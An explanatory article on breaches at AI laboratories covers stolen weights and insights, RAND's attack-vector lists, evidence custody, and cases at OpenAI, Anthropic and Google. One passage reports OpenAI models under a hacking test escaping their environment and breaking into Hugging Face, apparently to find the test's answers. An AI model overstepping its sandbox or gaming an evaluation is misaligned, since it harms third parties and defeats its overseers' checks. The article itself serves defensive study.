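# Security breaches at AI laboratories and the handling of leaked or recovered technical records

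## What AI laboratories hold and what counts as a breach

An AI laboratory is an organisation that develops and trains artificial intelligence models, usually a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It holds confidential material, including its models, the code and know-how behind them, test results, customers' data, and records of what its systems have done. Competitors, governments, criminals and journalists all have reasons to want some of this material. A security breach is access to a laboratory's systems, premises or information by someone it has not authorised. The records that come out of a breach, whether an intruder publishes them or an investigator restores them, raise questions about whether they are genuine, who may print them, and what a court can still do about them. The answers depend a good deal on what the intruder reached, since a stolen model is a much more serious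 loss than a stolen password.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, treats them as among a laboratory's most valuable assets because they embody the computing power, data and refinements of method that went into training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The copy then runs without the restrictions and monitoring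 that the laboratory applies to its own service.

A laboratory's source code consists of the programs it uses to prepare data, train models and serve them to customers. A thief who takes it gets the laboratory's methods but not a trained model, and perhaps also learns enough about the laboratory's systems to help with a later attack. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that researchers got into OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service that hosts code, in September 2026 with the help of a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

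Training data is less exclusive. Laboratories often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, so a determined competitor could collect much of the same material. A thief saves the labour of selecting and cleaning it. A list of the sources might also interest copyright owners.

Evaluation material comprises the tests that a laboratory sets its models, the solutions, and the results. Solutions are useful for cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. By OpenAI's first account, they were looking for the answers to the test, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports. Results are sensitive because they show what dangerous things a model can do and where its safeguards fail, possibly before any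 regulator knows. Unpublished discoveries are also sensitive. The US National Security Agency has called unspecified findings by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anyone who stole such a finding would have it before the owners of the affected systems had changed their encryption.

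AI laboratories also hold customer data and conversations. People type medical worries, draft contracts and their employers' code into chatbots. A thief can use this material for blackmail, fraud or commercial spying, which mostly harms people outside the laboratory.

Credentials are the passwords and access keys that systems accept as proof of identity. They matter mainly for the access they give to other things. The models that entered Hugging Face, for example, used stolen credentials together with previously unknown software flaws. A laboratory that notices the loss of a credential can cancel it, which it cannot do with a copy of its weights.

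Agent logs are the newest kind of record that AI laboratories hold. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, and its log records the commands it ran, the files it opened and often the reasoning it wrote. A thief could find the names of internal systems, fragments of code and sometimes a password in such a log. For an investigator, the log may be the only record of what happened. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not direct the July attack and did not know of it for several days. No employee could therefore have described it from memory. Hugging Face had its own traces of the attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that Hugging Face detected tens of thousands of automated actions and ran a forensic analysis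 of them.

### Algorithmic insights

The remaining asset is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on weights, defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system, for instance in efficiency or performance. Some insights concern training itself, such as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Others apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. Still others make a finished model cheaper or better to run. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights at lower numerical precision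 so that they take up less memory.

The definition leaves out computing power, raw datasets and the weights, as well as public knowledge, unless a laboratory has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. A new method of cleaning data therefore counts as an insight, but the cleaned dataset does not. The scheme that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used to code their discussions with twenty experts included knowledge of what does not work, which is easily overlooked. A competitor that learns a laboratory spent six months on a dead end can avoid repeating the work.

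Four properties affect how hard an insight is to guard:

- Size: how much information someone would have to carry away. One person can memorise a tuning trick, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: how many people need the insight to do their jobs.
- Medium: where it resides, whether in code, documents, slides, a model's weights or somebody's memory.
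- Observability: whether outsiders can detect it from the behaviour of the finished system.

A training recipe makes a good test case, because the same recipe can exist as code, as a document and as knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability with far less computing power than competitors need. A researcher on another team asks about it on Slack, an office messaging service. A colleague pastes the full recipe, with settings and internal analysis, into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Applied to the three forms, the first three properties look roughly like this:

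| | As code | As a document | As knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Too long to memorise, but quick to copy | A few pages, which a phone camera can capture | The main idea fits into a few sentences; exact settings are harder to remember |
| Access | Engineers who run or maintain the training | Everyone in the channel, whether they need it or not | The developers and anyone they have told |
| Medium | Repositories and developers' machines | The channel, the laptop, any later slides | Memory and conversation |
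| Likely way out | Copying from the company's systems | Theft or forwarding of the file | A well-placed question at a conference |

Observability is the same in all three columns because it concerns the model that the recipe produces. A recipe that only saves computing power may leave no visible sign in the model's answers, although an unexpectedly low price could make competitors suspicious. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, was much easier for outsiders to notice.

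Even if the company in the example locks its repository, the recipe can still leak from the laptop, or in conversation over dinner if the laptop has been wiped. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular safeguards to particular types of insight, and why their list of 44 attack vectors (distinct routes to protected material) extends well beyond hacking.

### Weights and insights compared

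A thief can use a stolen weight file immediately without understanding how it was made, whereas an insight is useful only to someone who can build with it, though that person can keep using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a competitor who obtained the core of RLHF before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Such an advantage may last weeks or years, depending on how soon someone else has the same idea.

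Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with an order of magnitude less computing power and money. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, but that sum excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so a small criminal group that obtained the same methods could do little with them except sell them.

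The value of a single stolen insight is less clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a laboratory that caught up on a year's methods overnight would need about a third of the computing power for the same result. But the average includes both published and secret methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the two, and finds that proprietary techniques do less to advance the frontier than to produce smaller, more efficient models, where they matter about as much as shared progress. A thief who wants a cheap, capable model therefore probably gains more than one who hopes to overtake the leader. These estimates are only a partial guide, because they come from existing models and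 cannot measure the value of a technique that nobody has yet used in one, which is presumably what a spy would most like to have.

Weights are easier to protect than insights. RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which leaves time for monitoring to detect the transfer, while a page of notes takes a fraction of a second. Most people who work with the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a laboratory can put it behind an interface that resists copying. Even the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels keeps weights on servers and off laptops. Laboratories can't practically restrict insights in a similar way, because researchers have to write them down and discuss them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. The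 most valuable ones aren't necessarily the longest to explain. Participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could have leaked through casual conversation at a party.

Size will offer less protection, however, if small models keep reaching the performance that once required large ones, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports they have done. A thief can also work out some of a laboratory's techniques from its weights, so fully protecting a laboratory's insights requires guarding its weights too.

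### Breach, exposure, leak and theft

Each of these words describes a different fact that needs its own proof, though news reports often use them interchangeably. In the table below, the examples of exposure and theft are invented and the others are real.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Someone without authorisation gains access to systems, premises or information | OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's production database |
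| Exposure | A mistake leaves material within reach of outsiders, whether or not anyone takes it | An engineer sets a folder of test results to "public" and corrects the setting a week later |
| Leak | Confidential material passes to outsiders, by whatever route | A language model belonging to Meta appears online in 2023 |
| Theft | Someone deliberately takes or copies material without any right to it | An engineer copies training code to a private account before joining a competitor |
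| Recovered record | A log, file or recording that investigators restore, seize or reconstruct after a breach | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the automated actions in the July attack |

An event can fall under one or more of these terms. An employee who is authorised to read a document and gives it to a reporter causes a leak but not a breach. An exposure may occur without anyone viewing the data. Data theft leaves the original in place, so a laboratory's most valuable file can be stolen without anything appearing to be missing. A breach does not depend on motive. The researchers who reached OpenAI's repository committed a breach unless OpenAI had authorised the test, and the intruder at Hugging Face was software that no human had told to go there.

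In September 2026 the French laboratory Mistral denied a new breach while someone was offering code for sale that closely resembled the code leaked in May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). The denial is consistent with the offer, because code taken in one breach can be sold more than once. A new offer is evidence that the seller has some code, but it is little evidence of when or how the code left the company.

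### Hashes, custody and provenance

*Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that digital data are easy to change but that powerful techniques can detect changes. The basic tool is the hash, a short value that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. NIST likens it to a fingerprint and says that changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a terabyte of model weights.

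A reporter who receives a file can record its hash the same day. If someone recalculates the hash a year later and gets the same value, the file has not changed, but the match is not evidence that the file was genuine when it arrived. A different value does not prove that the wording changed, because opening and saving a document may be enough to alter the hash.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Under NIST's entry on *chain of custody*, the record should include the name of each person who handled the item, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose. In forensic work, the record runs from collection to the item's final return or disposal, according to NIST's lexicon entry *Chain Of Custody*. An engineer who secures a server's logs after a breach would note the time, compute a hash, lock the original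 away and give the analyst a copy. If the disk is then left on an open desk over a weekend, the chain has a gap, but the engineer can use the earlier hash to show that nobody altered the contents.

Provenance goes back further than custody. NIST describes *provenance* as the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a system and its data. For a leaked memo, this means who wrote it, where the laboratory kept it, who copied it, and who handled it before it reached the reporter. A newsroom can document custody perfectly from the moment the memo arrives and still know almost nothing about its provenance, because the source may be anonymous, may have edited the file, or may not know who had it before.

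## Tracing how the records got out

A laboratory often learns that its records have got out when a reporter calls for comment or a stranger offers its code for sale. Investigators then have to work back to the point where the material left. RAND's two lists of attack vectors are useful partly because many of the routes on them involve something other than hacking, the obvious guess in a company full of engineers.

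### RAND's map of the routes

In 2024, RAND listed 38 vectors for stealing weights, and in 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 for stealing insights. Both lists use the same nine categories.

| Category | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Deceiving an employee into giving up a password |
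| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks identities |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 | Reconstructing a model through its public service |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Breaking into a building |
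| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Going through a supplier that holds the laboratory's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Total | 38 | 44 | |

The first four rows, which cover conventional hacking, fall from 15 vectors to 10 between the two lists, while the rows for nontrivial access, physical access and human intelligence together rise from 15 to 25. These totals depend on how finely the lists divide each category, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a more likely route. The shift still makes sense, because insights leak easily in conversation.

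Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new: external surveillance, internal surveillance, looking over someone's shoulder, risks from former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), and poisoned training data that causes a model to collect or pass on secrets. US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters article that NDTV carried in 2026. This would presumably count as internal surveillance. The later list also differs from the earlier one in other ways. For instance, password cracking no longer has its own entry, and seduction now does.

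Each vector is a single technique, but a real operation usually chains several, often from different categories, so an investigator who has found one usually has more to find.

### How the experts judged the routes

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 list of attack vectors. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public. The last criterion matters for the most advanced techniques, and readers have to take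 the testimony on trust.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities. The lowest class, OC1, is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest, OC5, is roughly a thousand specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Insiders are grouped with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

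A score from 1 to 5 rates how likely one operation of the given class would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, so it doesn't estimate anyone's chances against OpenAI or Google. It also doesn't account for repeated attempts, which matter when an attack is easy to repeat. An amateur's single attempt may be hopeless, but one in ten thousand might succeed. RAND revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops, and discarded claims that a known case contradicted. It describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

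The experts agreed most about conventional hacking and less capable attackers. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and the capabilities of states. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as the signals it gives off, and about access to large stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. On attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed only that the uncertainty was substantial. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

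Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a smaller group of 20. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately, after filling in a structured assessment. Participants gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to the same five-point scale. These ratings are a weak basis for fine distinctions between vectors, but the broad findings don't depend on them. Participants consistently put human intelligence first, and the leaks they worried about were often accidental ones by employees at conferences or social events.

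"Securing AI Model Weights" judges several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including exposed credentials, faulty configurations, former employees, deception of staff and compromised software components. These attacks succeed mainly through lapses by the defender, which a foreign intelligence service can exploit as easily as a teenager can, so a simple entry point is poor evidence of an unsophisticated attacker.

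### Why known cases understate state operations

Counting published cases could lead an investigator to underestimate how often states attack technology companies. According to RAND, well-resourced intruders commonly stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but it fits the little that is public about the scale of state cyber operations. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 of them in 2011.

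Cost can mislead in the same direction. Analysts often judge an attack's feasibility by its price, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a popular web browser. A state that already maintains such tools can reuse them for much less, so it is unsafe to rule one out because the stolen material was not worth the expense. States have also used some methods for years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so any list of attack methods may omit some already in use.

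The public record of breaches at AI laboratories is also biased toward intruders who disclose what they did. Two of the four intrusions described below are known because the intruders reported them, one to a company that pays for such reports and the other to a company whose embarrassment was good publicity for the intruder. A spy would not have reported them. This bias is a reason to leave open the possibility that a state was behind a particular leak when the other evidence does not rule it out, but it is not evidence that one was.

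### Internal discussions at OpenAI, 2023

An outsider hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters article published by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The article gives neither the hacker's name nor the entry point.

The two statements are compatible, because employees can post valuable technical details in channels open to the whole company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. One of them and OpenAI itself said that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The conclusion that the intruder did not get into restricted channels, the code or the weights rests on OpenAI's own account of the breach.

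Material stolen from company-wide channels also does little by itself to narrow an investigation, because any employee's account would have given access to it. The intruder could have reached the same messages by deceiving an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting a fault in a connected service.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo that year about his concern that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members after the intrusion. Reuters does not report any evidence that the hack was a Chinese operation, though the sequence of events could suggest it.

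### Claude Mythos Preview and the suppliers, April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had limited access to selected companies and non-profit organisations. In April 2026 a handful of other people got access to it. They were linked to a group on the chat platform Discord, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, which summarises reporting by the news site HackRead.

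The published accounts agree that the unauthorized users got in through a contractor, but differ on what the contractor's worker did. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker used their own access to reach the model. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview* reports that attackers used the compromised credentials of someone at the contractor, who may therefore have been a victim rather than a culprit. The contractor's sign-in records might look much the same in either case, because both involve a valid credential. To determine which happened, an investigator would want to know which device and network the sessions came from, and whether the worker was active somewhere else at the time.

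The group also needed to know where the model was hosted. SC Media reports that the group worked this out from the way Anthropic names web addresses and from an earlier breach at a vendor. PointGuard AI identifies that vendor as Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. PointGuard AI is a security vendor summarising other people's reporting, so Mercor's involvement still needs confirmation from Mercor, Anthropic or someone with the logs. If PointGuard AI is right, the group used information lost at Mercor and then gained access through a worker at a contractor, and Anthropic's own systems might hold no trace of the first step.

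Anthropic's statements about the scope of the breach differ in how much they claim. SC Media reports a spokesperson saying that the breach affected no Anthropic systems and stayed within the vendor's environment. According to PointGuard AI, a spokesperson told Euronews Next that Anthropic was investigating and had not yet seen evidence of activity beyond that environment. The second statement is easier to defend early on, because a company can safely make the first only after someone has examined complete logs from both its own systems and the vendor's.

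Even the stronger statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because it only describes whose computers the intruders touched. Anthropic was trying to control use of the model, and intruders could use it from the vendor's environment. Unauthorised use is still a much smaller loss than stolen weights, because Anthropic can close an account.

### OpenAI's forum and employee accounts, July 2026

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's code repository on 25 July 2026. The date comes from their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they published about seven weeks later. The entry made news that September.

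The researchers combined a fault in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum with one in OpenAI's own single sign-on, the system that lets one login serve several services. Together, these faults gave them control of several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees had connected their accounts to other services, including the one that stores OpenAI's code, so the researchers had a route from a public forum that held nothing very secret to the company's main internal repository.

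As proof, the researchers used an employee's Codex to submit a pull request, a proposed change that the owners of the code can accept or reject. This was good evidence because OpenAI could find the request in its own records, without relying on screenshots, and the researchers did not need to copy anything secret. They add that they could potentially have reached many other connected services. An investigator should keep this possible access separate from what the researchers actually opened.

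Both the researchers and OpenAI describe limits to the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers say they stopped at once and neither studied nor downloaded the source code. The pull request cannot prove this because it shows what they could do but not what they read, though OpenAI's access logs should be able to. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, and that the weights are elsewhere. Reuters's sources said that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They added that the code's density may once have deterred intruders, which is less of an obstacle now that AI agents can search it.

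AI also helped the researchers get in. An earlier Claude model had failed to produce a working attack on the forum, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded after its release on 24 July, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. The operation took less than 72 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers had an authorised version of Claude with looser restrictions on security work, and that they did the later steps by hand. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do.

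OpenAI fixed the flaw in its own systems within about 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward. Tom's Hardware describes the researchers as working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. India TV reports that the reward covered only the flaw in OpenAI's systems, because the forum software was outside the programme's scope. The payment therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had authorised every step in advance.

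The sign-in fault was also an accidental exposure. OpenAI had made a configuration mistake that left employees' accounts within reach of anyone who controlled the forum, and outside researchers found it. Fixing the fault in 14 hours limits future damage, but the people who find such a fault cannot tell whether someone else found it earlier without reporting it. Only records from the whole period of the mistake can settle that, and a laboratory that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot fully investigate a fault that has existed for six months.

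### Anthropic's business systems, October 2026

Cathedral is a start-up that sells AI-driven hacking and defence to the US military and government. Its founders are former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a defunct federal cost-cutting initiative. In October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported on a draft in which Cathedral claimed to have breached Anthropic. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the main claims and much of Anthropic's answer. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* give further details.

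| Point | Cathedral's claim | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Its AI agents exploited flaws in third-party business software | Cathedral had first spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's software directly |
| Time | Less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information | The failed days came before this |
| Material reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, and Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records |
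| Material not reached | | Claude users' conversations, source code and model weights |
| Detection | It notified Anthropic of what its agents had found | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before the notification, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Programme rules | It submitted the results through Anthropic's bug bounty programme | Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity |
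| Use by others | Weaknesses in ordinary business software endanger even advanced organisations | No evidence that anyone else exploited these flaws |

The two sides agree on the route and that access occurred, which is more than investigators can usually count on. They disagree mainly about how much it matters. The claims about salaries and job offers fit Anthropic's description, since a human resources system holds that kind of information.

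It is less clear what Cathedral saw on Slack. A Reuters report carried by NDTV said Cathedral reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's reply in that report mentions contact information and account records but does not address the channels. Its list of what Cathedral did not reach also omits algorithmic insights explained in staff messages, which are neither source code nor weights. Anthropic's denial could therefore be accurate even if Cathedral saw a valuable technique. To resolve this, Anthropic would have to say which channels the agents opened and what was in them.

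The 12-hour figure leaves out the earlier failures, and in Yildirim's account it is the time taken to *find paths* to the information, which may be shorter than the time taken to collect it. The figure does support the claim that a team which could not break Anthropic's own software found the surrounding business software easier. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". This is not always true, since a laboratory can limit what each vendor's product can reach, but it describes this case well.

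Anthropic's statements on detection and on the rules are slightly in tension. Monitoring that flagged "some" of the activity missed the rest, at least at first. Anthropic also says that Cathedral held back the full extent of what it did, so Anthropic's confidence about scope has to come from logs, not from Cathedral's report. For third-party software, the vendor may hold some of those logs. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, who credited Anthropic with a good response, told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the paths are closed.

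Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells the kind of capability it was demonstrating, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic is preparing to go public. Yildirim, Tangermann and TechRadar all draw on the *Post*'s report, so their articles add little independent evidence, and TechRadar mistakenly gives Cathedral's $1.4 billion valuation as Anthropic's. The two companies are the only sources for most of the disputed points.

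### Questions that tell the routes apart

An investigator can start by working out where every copy of the leaked material was kept. A leaked document may match the version in one folder but not the edited version in another, or contain a column that only one supplier received. Checking for such differences can rule out most of the organisation as the source in an afternoon. This method works badly for anything posted to a company-wide channel, as the OpenAI intrusion of 2023 illustrates, so investigators then have to use access records to narrow the search.

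The access logs should show whether the intruder used a valid credential. If not, the likely explanation is a security flaw or a faulty setting. If so, the investigator still has to find out whether its owner was the one using it. Unfamiliar devices and logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time available point to a stolen credential. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence of the owner's guilt, because a thief may be working from the owner's laptop.

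The next step is to identify the earliest abnormal event and whose system recorded it. In both the Mythos and the Cathedral cases, the path ran through other companies' products or staff, so an investigator who examined only Anthropic's servers would have missed the beginning of it. The laboratory needs to ask its suppliers for logs before they delete them, and to ask about breaches that seemed unrelated when they happened. It also helps to know before an emergency what the contract obliges a supplier to hand over.

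A configuration mistake may have left the records exposed. Investigators can use a record of configuration changes to date the mistake, and access logs from that date onwards to find out who accessed the records. If nobody did, the laboratory has had an exposure but not a breach. If the logs do not go back far enough, the laboratory does not know whether anyone did, and reporting "no evidence of access" can mislead readers into thinking that nobody did.

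The investigator should then separate what the intruder could reach, what they opened and what they copied. These often differ by orders of magnitude, and public statements mix them up. Hacktron's researchers were fairly careful to distinguish them. Network records can show that someone copied weights, but perhaps not that they copied a few paragraphs about a training method.

When the digital records show no sign of a leak, the remaining possibilities include a conversation, a photograph of a screen, a former employee's memory and a recorder in the room. Interviews, visitor lists and travel records are more useful here than server logs. If the information is an insight, a competitor may instead have inferred it from the finished model's behaviour or had the same idea independently. The competitor's dated research notes would be strong evidence of that, if a court or an agreement ever makes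 them available.

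## Finding and investigating an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person whose work gives them access to a laboratory's systems or premises. Theft by an insider lacks most of the signs that give away an outside intruder, because the insider uses a valid password and their usual laptop, and often needs the files for their job. An engineer might open forty design documents in an afternoon to steal them or to prepare a presentation, and the access log would look much the same in either case.

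Insiders do not always need to copy files, since they can photograph, overhear or remember much of what they want. The Wire China, which covered the trial of Google engineer Linwei Ding, reported that in August 2022 his business partner Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal document library and whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job.

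Ding copied files, and prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, made recordings, so investigators in both cases had more evidence to find than usual. An insider who relied on memory alone would probably never have come to trial.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. From 21 May 2022 until the following spring, he uploaded to a personal account internal documents about Google's AI infrastructure, but not a model. The documents described the company's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

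Published counts of the files differ mainly because the case grew. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in 2024, puts the count at more than 500. The department raised the figure to more than 1,000 in 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that the government's eventual total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

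Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' identifiers and folder names that the company's alert software relied on. The software was therefore less likely to flag the PDFs than the original documents. Google logged the uploads, but it was logging about six million uploads and downloads a day, and nobody looked at Ding's for a year and a half. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who studies Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific".

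Google nearly found out in early December 2023. Its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account, some with information about employees, and suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Fuller noticed that Ding's room was very dark. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and Fuller closed the case.

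On the same day, as on 4 and 6 December, a colleague scanned Ding's access badge at a Google building in the United States, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The network address of Ding's laptop placed him in China, so Google could have exposed the deception by comparing the badge and network records it already held. The signed statement did not stop Ding from keeping the stolen files. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, after he had promised that he no longer had them.

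A tip exposed Ding. In November he had given a presentation to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan, and said he could replicate Google's computing platform. Someone outside Google told the company about the presentation two or three days after he resigned. Google's security staff suspended his network access within an hour and found the uploads when they searched his network history. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google's monitoring too much credit by saying that the company detected the theft.

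Google left the laptop unlocked overnight. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, failed to log in to the network and deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop before Google locked it. The logs survived. Google's staff collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched Ding's house on 6 January, a day before his flight to Beijing.

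The upload logs tied Ding's work laptop to an account in his own name, and his lawyers accepted that he had taken notes but disputed why. They said he kept the notes to retain knowledge of his own work and never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them afterwards. They relied on timing to rule out the innocent explanation. Ding made his first uploads in the month of his first video call with Yuan, and Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they argued he uploaded more whenever investors asked for technical detail.

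Prosecutors also had evidence of deceit. Ding had named a Google vice-president as a referee for a start-up programme, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up. When the programme asked for a phone call, he downloaded a voice changer. This evidence is less useful than the timing, because someone who only wanted to hide a second job might have done the same.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A judge had excluded his FBI interview from the trial because the agents had not read him his rights, although he could reasonably have believed that he was not free to leave.

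In June the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, refused a new trial and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not prove the required knowledge or intent "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe". Ding did not apply to a Shanghai government talent programme until late 2023, months after he uploaded the files. An insider's intent late in a scheme may be weak evidence of his intent when he took the files.

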